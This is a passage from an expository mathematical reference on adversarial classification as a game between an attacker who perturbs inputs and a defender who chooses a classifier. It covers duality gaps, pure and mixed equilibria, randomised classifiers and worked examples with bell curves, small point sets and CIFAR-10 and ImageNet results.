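For the two bell curves, a direct calculation confirms the gap. Under the mass penalty with λ = 0.1, an attacker who moves second gets 0.294 against the minimax threshold at 0. If the attacker commits first, the defender can pick the better of two thresholds, 0 and 0.5. The attacker then gets the lower of its two payoffs, which is at most any weighted average of them. With weights of 0.9 on the threshold at 0 and 0.1 on the threshold at 0.5, the attacker's best average payoff from each input is as follows.

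| Where the input starts | Positive input, in both cases | Negative input, threshold at 0 | Negative input, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over all inputs, the attacker gets at most 0.282 against the weighted pair, so committing first loses at least 0.012. This calculation does not assume that the attacker has an optimal attack map. It works for any minimax classifier whose band contains both classes, because it uses the comparison with which Pinot and colleagues show that a mixture of two classifiers can beat one. Their strict inequality therefore holds under the mass penalty whenever a minimax classifier exists.

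Even so, a strict gap implies less about transferable attacks than the slogan suggests. The left-hand side measures an attack against the best classifier a defender could choose after seeing it. In practice, attacks are usually transferred to classifiers whose designers had not seen them. For example, if ten companies each train a classifier with its threshold at 0, a single attack aimed at 0 is optimal against all ten.

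Pinot and colleagues also write that an attack that works on all classifiers "will never be optimal against any of them". A gap doesn't imply this either. Matching pennies has a gap, but heads guarantees Odd as much as any single choice can, and it is Odd's best response when Even plays tails.

By contrast, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) find an equilibrium in *Adversarial Example Games*, where the attacker can't query the target and knows only which hypothesis class it belongs to. They let the attacker randomise, and prove that if the loss and the hypothesis class are both convex, the order of play makes no difference, so the attacker loses nothing by committing first. For logistic regression, where the classifier is linear, the attack at equilibrium is deterministic. It shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, provided that none of the optimal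 classifier's weights is zero.

The two results are compatible because the games differ. In Bose and colleagues' game, the attacker incurs no penalty, and the players compete over a smooth loss instead of the error rate. The choice of loss matters because, as Meunier and colleagues point out, no convex loss is a good substitute for counting errors under attack. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) also proves that the two values are equal for losses of the kind used in training, again without a penalty, and suggests that this helps explain why attacks transfer.

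Some of the loss from transferring an attack in practice comes from how researchers build it. Bose and colleagues trained a network to generate attacks without access to the target. It outperformed earlier methods by a relative average of 29.9% against undefended models and 47.2% against robust ones. The order of play was the same for its attacks and the earlier ones, so it can't explain the difference.

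### An unstable classifier can still be the best one

Pinot and colleagues also conclude that no deterministic defence is proof against every attack. If this means that no single classifier is the best response to every attack, it is true of the bell curves, where the attacks aimed at 0 and at 0.5 call for different thresholds. But few games have a strategy that is best against everything the opponent might do. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, for example, have none.

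A defender whose opponent can inspect the classifier needs a minimax classifier, and Pinot and colleagues say that they mainly take this defender's point of view. For the bell curves, the threshold at 0 is minimax, so it is a reasonable choice against an attacker who adapts to the classifier. It is unstable because the defender could do better by switching to another classifier if the attacker never changed the attack.

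Minimax classifiers also exist well beyond this example, at least for attacks without a penalty. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes how to construct one from a function that gives the probability of the label +1 at each point under an optimal attack. The classifier labels a point +1 wherever that probability is above one half. It is deterministic and has the lowest possible adversarial risk.

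With the mass penalty, the defender minimises a weighted average of the ordinary and worst-case error rates, which is close to an objective that researchers already use in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) starts from a different problem, finding the most robust classifier that reaches a given level of performance on unaltered inputs. It shows that, for convex losses and under some further assumptions, this problem is approximately equivalent to minimising a combination of the ordinary and adversarial losses.

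### What adversarial training aims at

Pinot and colleagues apply the theorem to adversarial training. They describe a defender who computes an effective attack φ and trains the classifier on the resulting examples. For this to work fully, φ would have to remain an optimal attack after training. They argue that it never does, and that adversarial training will therefore never achieve a perfect defence.

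A defender who trains only against the attack aimed at 0 ends up with either a threshold of 0.5 or the striped classifier, and both are vulnerable to a new attack that does more damage than the old one did. A low error rate on the attack used in training is therefore no evidence of robustness.

The standard method, however, recomputes the attack as the classifier changes, so the target is a minimax classifier. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023), for example, defines the loss by the worst permitted perturbation of each input, recomputed for every classifier. At the minimum, the attack is a best response to the classifier, but the classifier need not be a best response to the attack. Theorem 1 rules out only pairs in which each is a best response to the other. Whether training reaches the minimum or cycles is a separate question.

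The attack used in training also differs from the one in the theorem. Pinot and colleagues adversarially train their own networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes steps that increase the loss and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the budget. This attack has no penalty, and it generally moves inputs that are already misclassified or that it cannot push across the boundary. The theorem's penalty is meant to discourage both kinds of move.

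In those experiments, an ordinary network classified 88% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under attack. The adversarially trained network classified 83% and 42% correctly. The lack of an equilibrium doesn't explain these errors, since a minimax classifier can exist without one. One known obstacle is that training has to replace the error count with a smoother loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) notes that no convex loss guarantees, for every distribution of inputs, that minimising it under attack also minimises the adversarial error rate. For an important group of losses, the guarantee holds for a given distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is essentially unique.

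## What changes when perturbing is free?

Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by moving inputs unnecessarily, and the game with the two bell curves has a pure equilibrium. The defender puts the threshold at 0. The attacker uses the full budget on every input, moving positive inputs left by 0.5 and negative inputs right by 0.5.

### The bell curves without a penalty

The slide raises the error rate to 0.309, the highest that any attack can cause against this threshold, so the attacker can't gain by switching.

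The defender can't gain by switching either. The slide moves the centres of the two curves to +0.5 and −0.5. Before the attack, the ratio of the positive density to the negative density at x is e²ˣ, and afterwards it is eˣ. Both ratios are above 1 exactly when x is above 0, so the attack weakens the evidence at each point without changing which label is more probable. The threshold at 0 is therefore Bayes-optimal for the moved inputs, and no other classifier, including a striped one, does better. Each strategy is a best response to the other, and the value of the game is 0.309.

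The nonexistence proof fails here because the positive inputs that start in the band between 0 and 0.5 leave it, but others replace them. The replacements start between 0.5 and 1 and make up 19.1% of the positive class. The negative inputs that land in the band make up 15.0% of the negative class. Positive inputs are still more common at every point in the band, so the defender has no reason to relabel it.

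The attacker gains nothing from the moves that refill the band, so any penalty above zero would stop them and the equilibrium would disappear.

The same pair of strategies is an equilibrium for any budget ε below 1, with value Φ(ε − 1), which is 0.227 for a budget of 0.25 and 0.401 for a budget of 0.75. At a budget of 1, the attacker can shift the two curves until they coincide, and every classifier then errs on half the inputs. With a larger budget, the attacker still does best to shift the curves by only 1, because shifting them further would let the defender gain by swapping the labels. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives the same threshold. For two bell curves of equal width, the optimal classifier is unique, apart from relabelling that makes no difference, exactly when the budget is less than half the distance between the centres.

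### Is a free attack realistic?

Pinot and colleagues present this equilibrium themselves in a drawing of two bell curves and call it "trivial" and "pathological". They object that it depends on unnecessary moves, which is why they added the penalty.

The usual attacker nevertheless faces no penalty for perturbing inputs. Pydi and Jog point out that the standard definition of adversarial risk includes no such penalty, and Mądry and colleagues' account of adversarial training uses that definition. Unnecessary perturbations don't affect the measured robustness of a given classifier.

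The objection also assumes that the attacker carries out the whole attack map, which would mean altering everything a car's camera might see. But one can treat the map as a plan for whichever input the attacker targets. Someone who alters one image in a million still needs to know how to alter that image. If the attacker picks targets at random, the adversarial risk is the error rate on the targeted images.

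The moves outside the bands do help an attacker who has to commit first, because they prevent the defender from working out an input's true label from where it lands.

| | Attack on the two bands only | Slide of every input |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs moved | 15% | 100% |
| Error rate with the threshold at 0 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Error rate after the defender's best response | 0.067 | 0.309 |

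Without an attack, the error rate is 0.159. An attacker who commits to the band-only attack does worse than that, but the slide guarantees an error rate of 0.309. Even with a mass penalty, an attacker who moves first does better with the slide than with the band-only attack or no attack, as long as λ is below 0.15.

An attacker who moves second has no such motive, so this part of Pinot and colleagues' objection holds. In the equilibrium, the attacker is indifferent between many attacks and happens to choose one that gives the defender no reason to switch classifiers. Mixed equilibria, such as the one in matching pennies, also depend on this kind of indifference. But a small change in the payoffs of matching pennies only shifts the equilibrium probabilities, while a small penalty in this game removes the pure equilibrium.

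### How much does a small penalty change?

The exact equilibrium disappears for any λ above zero, but the players gain little by switching when λ is small. The following calculation, which is this reference's own, uses the mass penalty, the threshold at 0 and the full slide.

The defender still can't gain by switching, because the penalty doesn't depend on the classifier.

The attacker can gain a little. The slide moves every input, so it earns

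0.309 − λ.

The best response moves only the 15.0% of inputs in the two bands and earns

0.309 − 0.150λ.

The attacker therefore gains 0.850λ by switching. A pair of strategies is a δ-approximate equilibrium if neither player can gain more than δ by switching, and this pair is one with δ = 0.850λ.

The same two payoffs bound the duality gap. If the attacker moves second, the defender can set the threshold at 0 and limit the attacker's payoff to 0.309 − 0.150λ. If the attacker moves first, the slide guarantees the attacker at least 0.309 − λ. The gap is therefore at most 0.850λ. For λ = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.085 and, by the earlier comparison with a weighted pair of thresholds, at least 0.012.

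A different bound is tighter for larger penalties. An attacker who moves first can leave every input unperturbed and get 0.159, so the gap is also at most 0.150(1 − λ). The two bounds cross at λ = 0.15, and the gap can't exceed their value there, about 0.127, for any λ.

Under the norm penalty, the average distance is 0.5 for the slide and 0.040 for the best response, so the corresponding bound is 0.460λ.

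As λ falls to zero, the payoffs change smoothly, but at λ = 0 the attacker's set of best responses suddenly grows to include attacks that move inputs for no gain, such as the slide. Theorem 1 is about exact best responses, so an arbitrarily small penalty is enough for it to hold. A penalty that small barely affects the defender's error rates.

### An equilibrium for any two classes

The equilibrium doesn't depend on the symmetry or simplicity of the bell curves. Pydi and Jog proved in 2021, and in an expanded version in 2022, that the free game has a pure equilibrium for any two distributions of inputs. Their attacker chooses how to move the whole distribution of each class, with a limit on how far any part can move.

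They express the limit with the infinity-Wasserstein distance, written W∞. To define it, consider a plan for turning one distribution μ into another distribution ν. The plan, called a coupling, records how much probability goes from each place to each other place. Its cost is the longest distance over which it moves any probability, ignoring events of probability zero. W∞ is the lowest such cost:

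W∞(μ, ν) = inf over couplings of ess sup ‖x − x′‖.

García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, contrast W∞ with the more familiar transport distances, which average the distance moved or a power of it. If a plan moves 1% of the probability by 10 units and leaves the rest in place, the average distance is 0.1 but the longest is 10. A limit on W∞ therefore matches a budget that applies to every input. In the bell-curve example, the positive curve centred at 1 and its slid version centred at 0.5 are exactly 0.5 apart in W∞.

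The defender in this game chooses a region A of the input space to label +1 and labels everything else −1. The attacker chooses distributions q₁ and q₋₁ with W∞(μ₁, q₁) ≤ ε and W∞(μ₋₁, q₋₁) ≤ ε. The error rate is

r(A, q₁, q₋₁) = P(Y = −1) q₋₁(A) + P(Y = +1) q₁(not A).

The theorem states that

sup_q inf_A r(A, q₁, q₋₁) = inf_A sup_q r(A, q₁, q₋₁),

and that some pair of distributions and some region attain the two optima, which makes them an equilibrium.

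On the left-hand side, the attacker fixes q₁ and q₋₁ first, so the defender's lowest error rate is the Bayes error for that pair. The value is therefore the highest Bayes error over all pairs the attacker can choose. In their abstract, Pydi and Jog call it the "minimum Bayes error" between two distributions, but that minimum is over classifiers, not pairs of distributions.

The assumptions are mild. The input space is ordinary d-dimensional space with any norm, so the attacker's budget can be Euclidean or per-coordinate. There are two labels, the payoff is the error rate, and the defender may choose any region with a well-defined volume. The classes need not be equally common, and their distributions need not have full support or densities.

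For data with densities, the conflict with Theorem 1 is not explained by the defender's freedom to choose any region rather than the penalty, even though Theorem 1 limited the defender to signs of continuous functions. Given an optimal region, the defender can use the distance to its edge as a score, positive inside and negative outside. This score is continuous, and its worst-case error rate equals the region's, because the points exactly ε from a region have zero volume and so zero probability.

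Pydi and Jog attribute the contrast to the penalty. They say the penalty replaces the limit on each move, but Pinot and colleagues keep that limit and add the penalty.

### Why the two values are equal

When the two labels are equally common, we can see why the order of play makes no difference by matching positive inputs with negative inputs at most 2ε away, covering as much probability as possible. The attacker can move both members of each matched pair to their midpoint, which is at most ε from either. The defender then sees a positive and a negative input at the same point and must get one of them wrong. If D is the share of each class left unmatched, an attacker who commits to this plan guarantees an error rate of at least ½(1 − D).

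The defender can limit the attacker to the same error rate. By a theorem Volker Strassen published in 1965, D is the largest possible excess of positive inputs in a region over negative inputs within 2ε of that region. The defender picks a region where the excess is this large, or as close to it as one likes, and labels every point within ε of the region +1 and every other point −1. The attacker then can't cause an error on a positive input that starts in the region or a negative input that starts more than 2ε away from it. The remaining inputs make up at most ½(1 − D) of the total.

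For the bell curves with a budget of 0.5, a suitable region is everything above 0.5. It contains 69.1% of positive inputs, and 30.9% of negative inputs lie within a distance of 1 from it, so D is 0.383. Labelling everything within 0.5 of the region as +1 puts the threshold at 0, and the value is ½(1 − 0.383) = 0.309, as found above.

Pydi and Jog generalise Strassen's theorem to classes of unequal size. This version of the argument works in any well-behaved space where every two points have a midpoint. It guarantees an optimum for the attacker but not the classifier when the classes are equal in size, and for neither when they are unequal. In such spaces the theorem therefore gives only an approximate equilibrium, with δ as small as one likes.

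To get an exact equilibrium in d-dimensional space, they use a result from robust statistics. Let v(A) be the share of a class that the attacker can move into a region A. For any two regions,

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

This is because an input that can reach the overlap of A and B can reach each of them, but one that can reach both may not be able to reach the overlap. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that this property guarantees a "least favourable" pair of distributions. The lowest error rate against that fixed pair equals the lowest worst-case error rate, so an attacker who commits to that pair does no worse by moving first. Huber and Strassen's work also gives the optimal region.

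Having only two labels is essential. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) cites the existence of an optimal deterministic classifier specifically for binary problems. An example constructed for this reference shows how a third label can break the equilibrium. Put three equally common classes at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and let the budget be 0.55. The attacker can move any two classes to the midpoint of the side between them, but no point is within reach of all three. An attacker who moves first can send half of each class to each of its two nearest midpoints, which makes the defender wrong half the time. No attack guarantees more, because at most two classes can land at any one point. A deterministic defender who moves first can protect at most one class, by giving its label to every point it can reach. Those points include the midpoints it shares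 with the other two classes, so the attacker can make the defender wrong on both of those classes. The defender's error rate is then two thirds, which leaves a duality gap of one sixth even though perturbing is free.

### Two meanings of a pure attack

Pydi and Jog call their equilibrium pure because the classifier chooses a single region and the attacker a single pair of distributions. But the attacker may choose distributions that no attack map produces. If a class has positive probability at a single point, for example, the attacker may move part of that probability to one place and the rest to another. Meunier and colleagues allow the same moves and describe the attacker as randomised, since inputs at the same point with the same label can end up in different places. In the 2021 version of their paper, Pydi and Jog also list this attacker's perturbations as "random" and those of attack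 maps as "deterministic". In Meunier and colleagues' terms, the theorem pairs a deterministic classifier with an attacker who may have to randomise.

Meunier and colleagues note that an attacker facing a fixed classifier always has a best response that sends each labelled input to a single place. Splitting an input among several places can therefore help only an attacker who commits first.

A small example, also made for this reference, shows the difference. Suppose the labels are equally common, all the negative inputs are at 0, and half of the positive inputs are at −1 and the other half at 1. Meunier and colleagues use this arrangement with a budget of 1 and two particular classifiers, but here the budget is 0.5 and the defender may choose any classifier.

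If the attacker may split the negative inputs, it can send half to −0.5 and half to 0.5, and move each positive input to the nearer of these points. Both labels are then equally common at each point, so every classifier errs on half the inputs. The defender can guarantee an error rate of one half by labelling everything +1. These two strategies form an equilibrium of the kind Pydi and Jog describe.

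An attack map has to send all the negative inputs to the same point. If that point is 0.5, only the positive inputs from 1 can also be moved there. The defender then labels 0.5 as −1 and everything else as +1, and errs on a quarter of the inputs. No other map does better for the attacker. But a deterministic defender who moves first can't get the error below one half. To classify the negative inputs correctly, the defender would have to label everything from −0.5 to 0.5 as −1, and the attacker could then move all the positive inputs into that interval. Because the two values differ, there is no equilibrium if the attacker is limited to attack maps.

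The problem goes away if the negative inputs are spread over even a tiny interval around 0. The attacker can then move those left of 0 to −0.5 and the rest to 0.5, without sending any single point to both places. Only the inputs' final positions matter to the defender, so this works as well as tossing a coin for each input.

García Trillos and Slepčev report that if the original distribution has a density on a bounded region, an ordinary map can turn it into any other distribution on that region without moving anything farther than W∞. *L∞-optimal transport for a class of strictly quasiconvex cost functions* (2021) proves related results for other measures of distance. For such data, the equilibrium is pure in both senses. The bell curves extend over the whole line, but the slide is already an ordinary map. In a finite training set, each point has positive probability, so an attacker who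 commits to an attack on it may still benefit from splitting the probability at a point.

This also extends the estimate for small penalties beyond the bell curves. Suppose both classes have densities on a bounded region, so that attack maps are enough for an equilibrium of the free game, and let V be the value of that game. The mass penalty lowers the attacker's payoff by between 0 and λ. An attacker who moves first can therefore guarantee at least V − λ, and a defender who moves first can hold the attacker to at most V, so the duality gap is at most λ. Under the norm penalty, the gap is at most λε.

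Later work refined the theorem and extended it to other losses. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) presents it alongside a similar result for the smoother losses used in training, and concludes that neither player gains by choosing first in either game. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* restates the theorem for Borel sets, a slightly narrower family of regions than Pydi and Jog's, and both optima are still attained. For more than two labels, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies classifiers that output a probability for each label. At each midpoint in the triangle example, such a classifier can give probability one half to each of the two labels that can reach it, which lowers the worst-case error rate from two thirds to one half.

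## Does the answer depend on which classifiers the defender may choose?

Pydi and Jog's pure equilibrium requires that the defender can label any region of the input space +1. Real defenders choose from a narrower hypothesis class, such as linear classifiers or neural networks of a fixed design. If the class is narrow enough, there may be no pure equilibrium even when perturbing inputs carries no penalty. Meunier and colleagues give an example of this in which the defender has only two classifiers.

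### Two classifiers and three points

The inputs are the same as in the earlier example of splitting, with the negative half at 0 and the positive half divided equally between −1 and 1. The budget is now 1 instead of 0.5, and perturbing is still free. The defender's two classifiers have the scores

f₁(x) = −x − 1/2

f₂(x) = x − 1/2.

So f₁ outputs +1 to the left of −1/2, and f₂ outputs +1 to the right of 1/2. Without an attack, each classifier misclassifies one of the two positive groups, a quarter of all inputs.

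An attacker who knows the classifier can make it misclassify every input. Against f₁, the attacker moves the negative inputs to −1, where f₁ outputs +1, and the positive inputs to 0, where f₁ outputs −1. The attack on f₂ is the mirror image.

Moving the positive inputs to 0 fools both classifiers, so the attacker can do this without knowing which one the defender has chosen. The negative inputs are harder. At −1 they fool f₁ but not f₂, at 1 they fool f₂ but not f₁, and no point fools both. The game therefore reduces to two choices for each player, with these error rates:

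| | Negative inputs to −1 | Negative inputs to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1/2 |
| f₂ | 1/2 | 1 |

This is matching pennies with different stakes, so it has no pure equilibrium.

Suppose the defender picks f₁ or f₂ with equal probability for each input. The defender still misclassifies all the positive inputs, which contributes 1/2 to the error rate. The negative inputs are misclassified half the time, wherever the attacker moves them, which adds 1/4, for a total of 3/4. An attacker who picks each of the two columns with equal probability also gets 3/4 against either classifier. These two strategies form a mixed equilibrium, and the value of the game is 3/4.

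Even if the attacker can split the negative inputs between −1 and 1, there is no equilibrium with a deterministic defender. The split guarantees the attacker a payoff of 3/4, but against f₁ alone the attacker would get 1 by sending all the negative inputs to −1.

### Adding a third classifier

In an extension of the example that is original to this reference, the defender may also choose a classifier that outputs +1 everywhere. However the attacker moves the inputs, this classifier is wrong about every negative one and right about every positive one, so its risk is always 1/2.

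Now suppose the attacker moves all the inputs to 0. Both labels are equally common there, so every deterministic classifier is wrong at least half the time. The defender can't improve on the constant classifier, and the attacker can't raise that classifier's error above 1/2. This attack and the constant classifier therefore form a pure equilibrium with value 1/2. The attack sends each labelled input to a single point, so it is an ordinary attack map.

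If the defender has only these three classifiers, the constant one also forms an equilibrium with either attack in the table. Those pairs would not be equilibria in a larger hypothesis class. If the negative inputs are at −1 and the positive ones at 0, a classifier that outputs −1 at −1 and +1 at 0 makes no errors, so the defender would switch to it. The equilibrium with every input at 0 remains an equilibrium no matter how many classifiers the defender adds.

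The original game had no pure equilibrium because the defender had only two classifiers to choose from. But more choice does not always help. A defender who has only f₁ cannot switch, so f₁ and the attack aimed at it form a pure equilibrium with value 1. Adding f₂ destroys that equilibrium, and then adding the constant classifier creates a new one. A lack of classifiers does not explain why Pinot and colleagues' penalised game has no pure equilibrium, because the defender there can already use the sign of any continuous function.

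### When a set of classifiers contains the conflict

The conflict in the example arises at the negative inputs, where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same move. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues turn this observation into a general condition.

Suppose the defender draws a classifier at random from some mixture, and consider one labelled input (x, y). Let a be the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool at this input if the attacker knew which one it was. Let b be the highest probability of an error that the attacker can cause with a single move, without knowing which classifier the defender will draw. The difference,

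π(x, y) = a − b,

is called the matching penny gap. It is zero when one move fools every classifier that the attacker could fool separately.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk of a mixture equals the average worst-case risk of its classifiers minus the average gap, E[π(X, Y)]. The mixture therefore beats every single classifier in the hypothesis class exactly when

E[π(X, Y)] > (average risk of the classifiers in the mixture) − (lowest risk in the class).

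The equal mixture of f₁ and f₂ in the three-point example satisfies the condition. The gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 at the negative inputs and zero at the positive ones, so the average gap is 1/4. Both classifiers have a worst-case risk of 1, so the right-hand side is zero and the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

Adding the constant classifier lowers the best risk in the class to 1/2. The average risk of f₁ and f₂ is 1/2 higher than the constant classifier's, so the right-hand side becomes 1/2. The conflict between f₁ and f₂ remains, but it contributes only 1/4 to the left-hand side, so the condition fails. Mixtures that include the constant classifier fail the condition too.

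The condition concerns whether mixing helps, but it also bears on pure equilibria. In a pure equilibrium with value V, every classifier has a risk of at least V against the attacker's equilibrium strategy. The same is true of every mixture of classifiers, so no mixture can have a worst-case risk below V. Therefore, if mixing helps, there is no pure equilibrium. The converse follows from Meunier and colleagues' general theorem on mixed strategies. Under its assumptions, if mixing does not help and a minimax classifier exists, that classifier forms an equilibrium with an attacker who may split inputs.

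For two classifiers, the condition becomes simpler. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, let p be the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with one move. Mixing beats both classifiers if and only if p is greater than the difference between their worst-case risks, R₁ and R₂. When it is, the best mixture uses each classifier half the time and has a risk of

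½(R₁ + R₂ − p).

In the three-point example, p is 1/2 and both risks are 1, which again gives 3/4. Pairing a strong classifier with a weak one therefore helps little unless the two conflict at many inputs. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large p is hard to achieve in practice because attacks transfer between networks.

### Which hypothesis classes are free of it?

Some hypothesis classes contain no conflict. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues consider classifiers with parallel boundaries, where each one's positive region extends the previous one's by a fixed distance in every direction. Thresholds on a line that output +1 to their right are an example. The attacker's best move against a positive input is always to shift it left by the full budget, because this fools every threshold that the attacker could fool individually.

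With the two bell curves, the full slide is therefore a best response to every threshold. The penalty caused the earlier matching-pennies pattern between thresholds at 0 and 0.5.

Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions can conflict. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in the plane with a budget of 1. One positive point at (0, 1) has probability 1/2, and three negative points, at (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2), have probability 1/6 each. No linear classifier can protect the positive point, the bottom point and one of the outer points together, and the lowest worst-case risk for a linear classifier is 1/3. Two mirror-image classifiers achieve this risk. Each protects the positive point and a different outer point, but both are vulnerable at the bottom point. The attacker has to move the bottom point towards the left to fool one classifier and towards the right to fool the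 other, so it can't fool both at once. Choosing between the two classifiers with equal probability lowers the worst-case risk to 1/4, so the game has no pure equilibrium when the defender is limited to linear classifiers.

A pure equilibrium exists if the defender may choose from a slightly larger class that includes the classifier that outputs +1 only where both linear classifiers do. Its +1 region is a wedge, and it protects all four points; readers can check this from the coefficients that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues list. Its worst-case risk is zero, so it forms a pure equilibrium with any attack.

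The wedge also shows how their general result for two labels works. A mixture outputs +1 at each point with some probability. Choosing a cut-off and outputting +1 wherever that probability exceeds it gives a deterministic classifier. If the mixture contains finitely many classifiers, its worst-case risk is exactly the average of the cut-off classifiers' worst-case risks over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, so at least one cut-off classifier does as well as the mixture.

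The equal mixtures in the two examples each produce two such classifiers:

| | Mixture | +1 where either classifier outputs +1 | +1 where both output +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points on a line | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four points in the plane | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the three-point example, f₁ and f₂ never both output +1, so the last column is for the classifier that outputs −1 everywhere. That classifier does as well as the one that always outputs +1.

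A cut-off classifier's positive region is built from the original positive regions by taking unions and intersections. If the hypothesis class contains every region built this way, mixing finitely many of its classifiers brings no benefit. The class of all regions meets this condition, but the class of linear classifiers in the plane does not, because two half-planes can intersect in a wedge. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that results for unrestricted classifiers do not directly apply to neural networks with a fixed number of layers.

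In their most extreme example, all the data sit at a single point with one label. The class contains every linear classifier whose boundary just touches the circle of radius ε around that point. The attacker can fool any one of them, but only by moving the point to where that classifier's boundary touches the circle. Each classifier therefore has a worst-case risk of 1, while a uniform mixture of them all has a worst-case risk of zero. Here too, the mixture would be unnecessary if the class included a constant classifier with the right label.

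### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, conflicts can remain even when the defender may choose any classifier, as in the earlier triangle example. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study when this happens for data at finitely many points. They connect two points if their labels differ and the attacker can move both to the same place. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one of two connected points.

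One of their examples has five equally likely points in a ring, each with its own label and connected only to its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five, because any third would be next to one of them, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can lower the risk to 1/2 by giving each of two neighbours' labels a probability of one half wherever both points can be perturbed to the same input. In a ring of four or six points, a deterministic classifier could protect every other point and match the randomised one.

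With two labels, every connection joins a positive point and a negative point, so the labels alternate around any ring and every ring has an even number of points. This is part of why two labels cause no difficulty for unrestricted classifiers.

How the budget measures distance also matters. In the triangle example, any two of the three classes can meet but all three cannot. This can't happen with a per-coordinate budget, because the places each point can reach form a box, and if every two boxes overlap, they all share a point. Odd rings are still possible, and with enough labels, the advantage of randomising can come arbitrarily close to 1/2.

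### Games between trained models

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) also compute small games of this kind from trained networks in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. Each player has two options. The defender deploys either an ordinary image classifier or one built to withstand adversarial examples. The attacker cannot see or query the deployed model, so they prepare the altered images on a substitute model, choosing either an undefended or a defended one.

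They computed the payoffs for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The budget was 8/255 per coordinate for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They averaged the error rates over 12 undefended and 66 defended target models for CIFAR-10, and over 68 undefended and 17 defended ones for ImageNet. With VNI-FGSM, a variant of FGSM designed to transfer between models, the error rates in per cent were:

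| Deployed model | CIFAR-10, undefended substitute | CIFAR-10, defended substitute | ImageNet, undefended substitute | ImageNet, defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55 | 29.82 | 58.16 | 34.84 |
| Defended | 15.68 | 29.47 | 30.01 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the defended model has the lower error rate against both substitutes, so the defender deploys it. The attacker's best reply is to use a defended substitute. These choices form a pure equilibrium with an error rate of 29.47%.

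On ImageNet, the defender does better with the defended model when the attacker uses an undefended substitute, and with the undefended model when the substitute is defended. The attacker always does best by matching the defender's choice, so the game, like matching pennies, has only a mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the defender deploys an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker uses an undefended substitute 5.28% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%.

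Defending is worthwhile if it prevents more errors under attack than it introduces. Without an attack, defended models make more errors than undefended ones, by 6.30 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.12 on ImageNet. An attack prepared on a defended substitute adds fewer errors to defended models than to undefended ones, by 6.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.55 on ImageNet. Under this attack, defending therefore lowers the error rate by 0.35 points on CIFAR-10 but raises it by 1.57 on ImageNet.

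A margin of 0.35 points is small, and the CIFAR-10 result depends on the choice of substitute and attack. Fenaux and colleagues used a defended substitute of median robustness. With their least robust one, the undefended target would have had a lower error rate than the defended target, 22.28% against 22.61%, and the equilibrium would have been mixed. Five of the other eight attacks they tested also give mixed equilibria on CIFAR-10. If the attacker may choose among all nine attacks as well as the substitute, the CIFAR-10 equilibrium is pure again, with VNI-FGSM and a defended substitute, but the ImageNet equilibrium remains mixed.

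Fenaux and colleagues use these games to estimate how much a defender loses by revealing whether the deployed model is defended. Against VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, a defender who commits to one type of model and announces it does best with a defended one, and the error rate rises from 36.07% to 36.41%. Against the same attack on CIFAR-10, the announcement doesn't raise the error rate, because the game has a pure equilibrium. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, announcing raises the error rate in 11 of 18 games, by at most 1.04 percentage points.

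As in the three-point example, giving the defender a better option would restore a pure equilibrium on ImageNet. One such option would be a model that is as accurate as the undefended models on unaltered images and loses only as much accuracy to each attack as the defended models do. Its error rate would be 25.89% against an undefended substitute and 32.29% against a defended one, in each case lower than that of either existing option. The defender would always deploy this model, and the attacker would always use a defended substitute.

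## What does randomising achieve?

In the three-point example, neither player gains by moving second if both toss coins. Meunier and colleagues prove that this holds far more generally, since the duality gap is zero when both players may randomise.

### The theorem on mixed strategies

The defender chooses a probability distribution μ over classifiers and draws a new classifier for each input. The attacker chooses a distribution Q of moved inputs within the budget and, as in Pydi and Jog's game, may split inputs that start at the same point. An attacker who moves second knows μ but not which classifier the defender will draw. The players compete over the average loss,

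L(μ, Q) = E[ℓ(h, x, y)],

where h comes from μ and the labelled input (x, y) from Q.

The theorem requires a loss that lies between zero and some fixed bound and that is, for each classifier, upper semicontinuous in the input. This means that when a sequence of inputs approaches a point, the loss at that point is at least as high as the limit of the losses along the way. The error count satisfies this condition if the scores are continuous and a score of zero counts as an error, because misclassified inputs can then only approach another misclassified input. Under these conditions,

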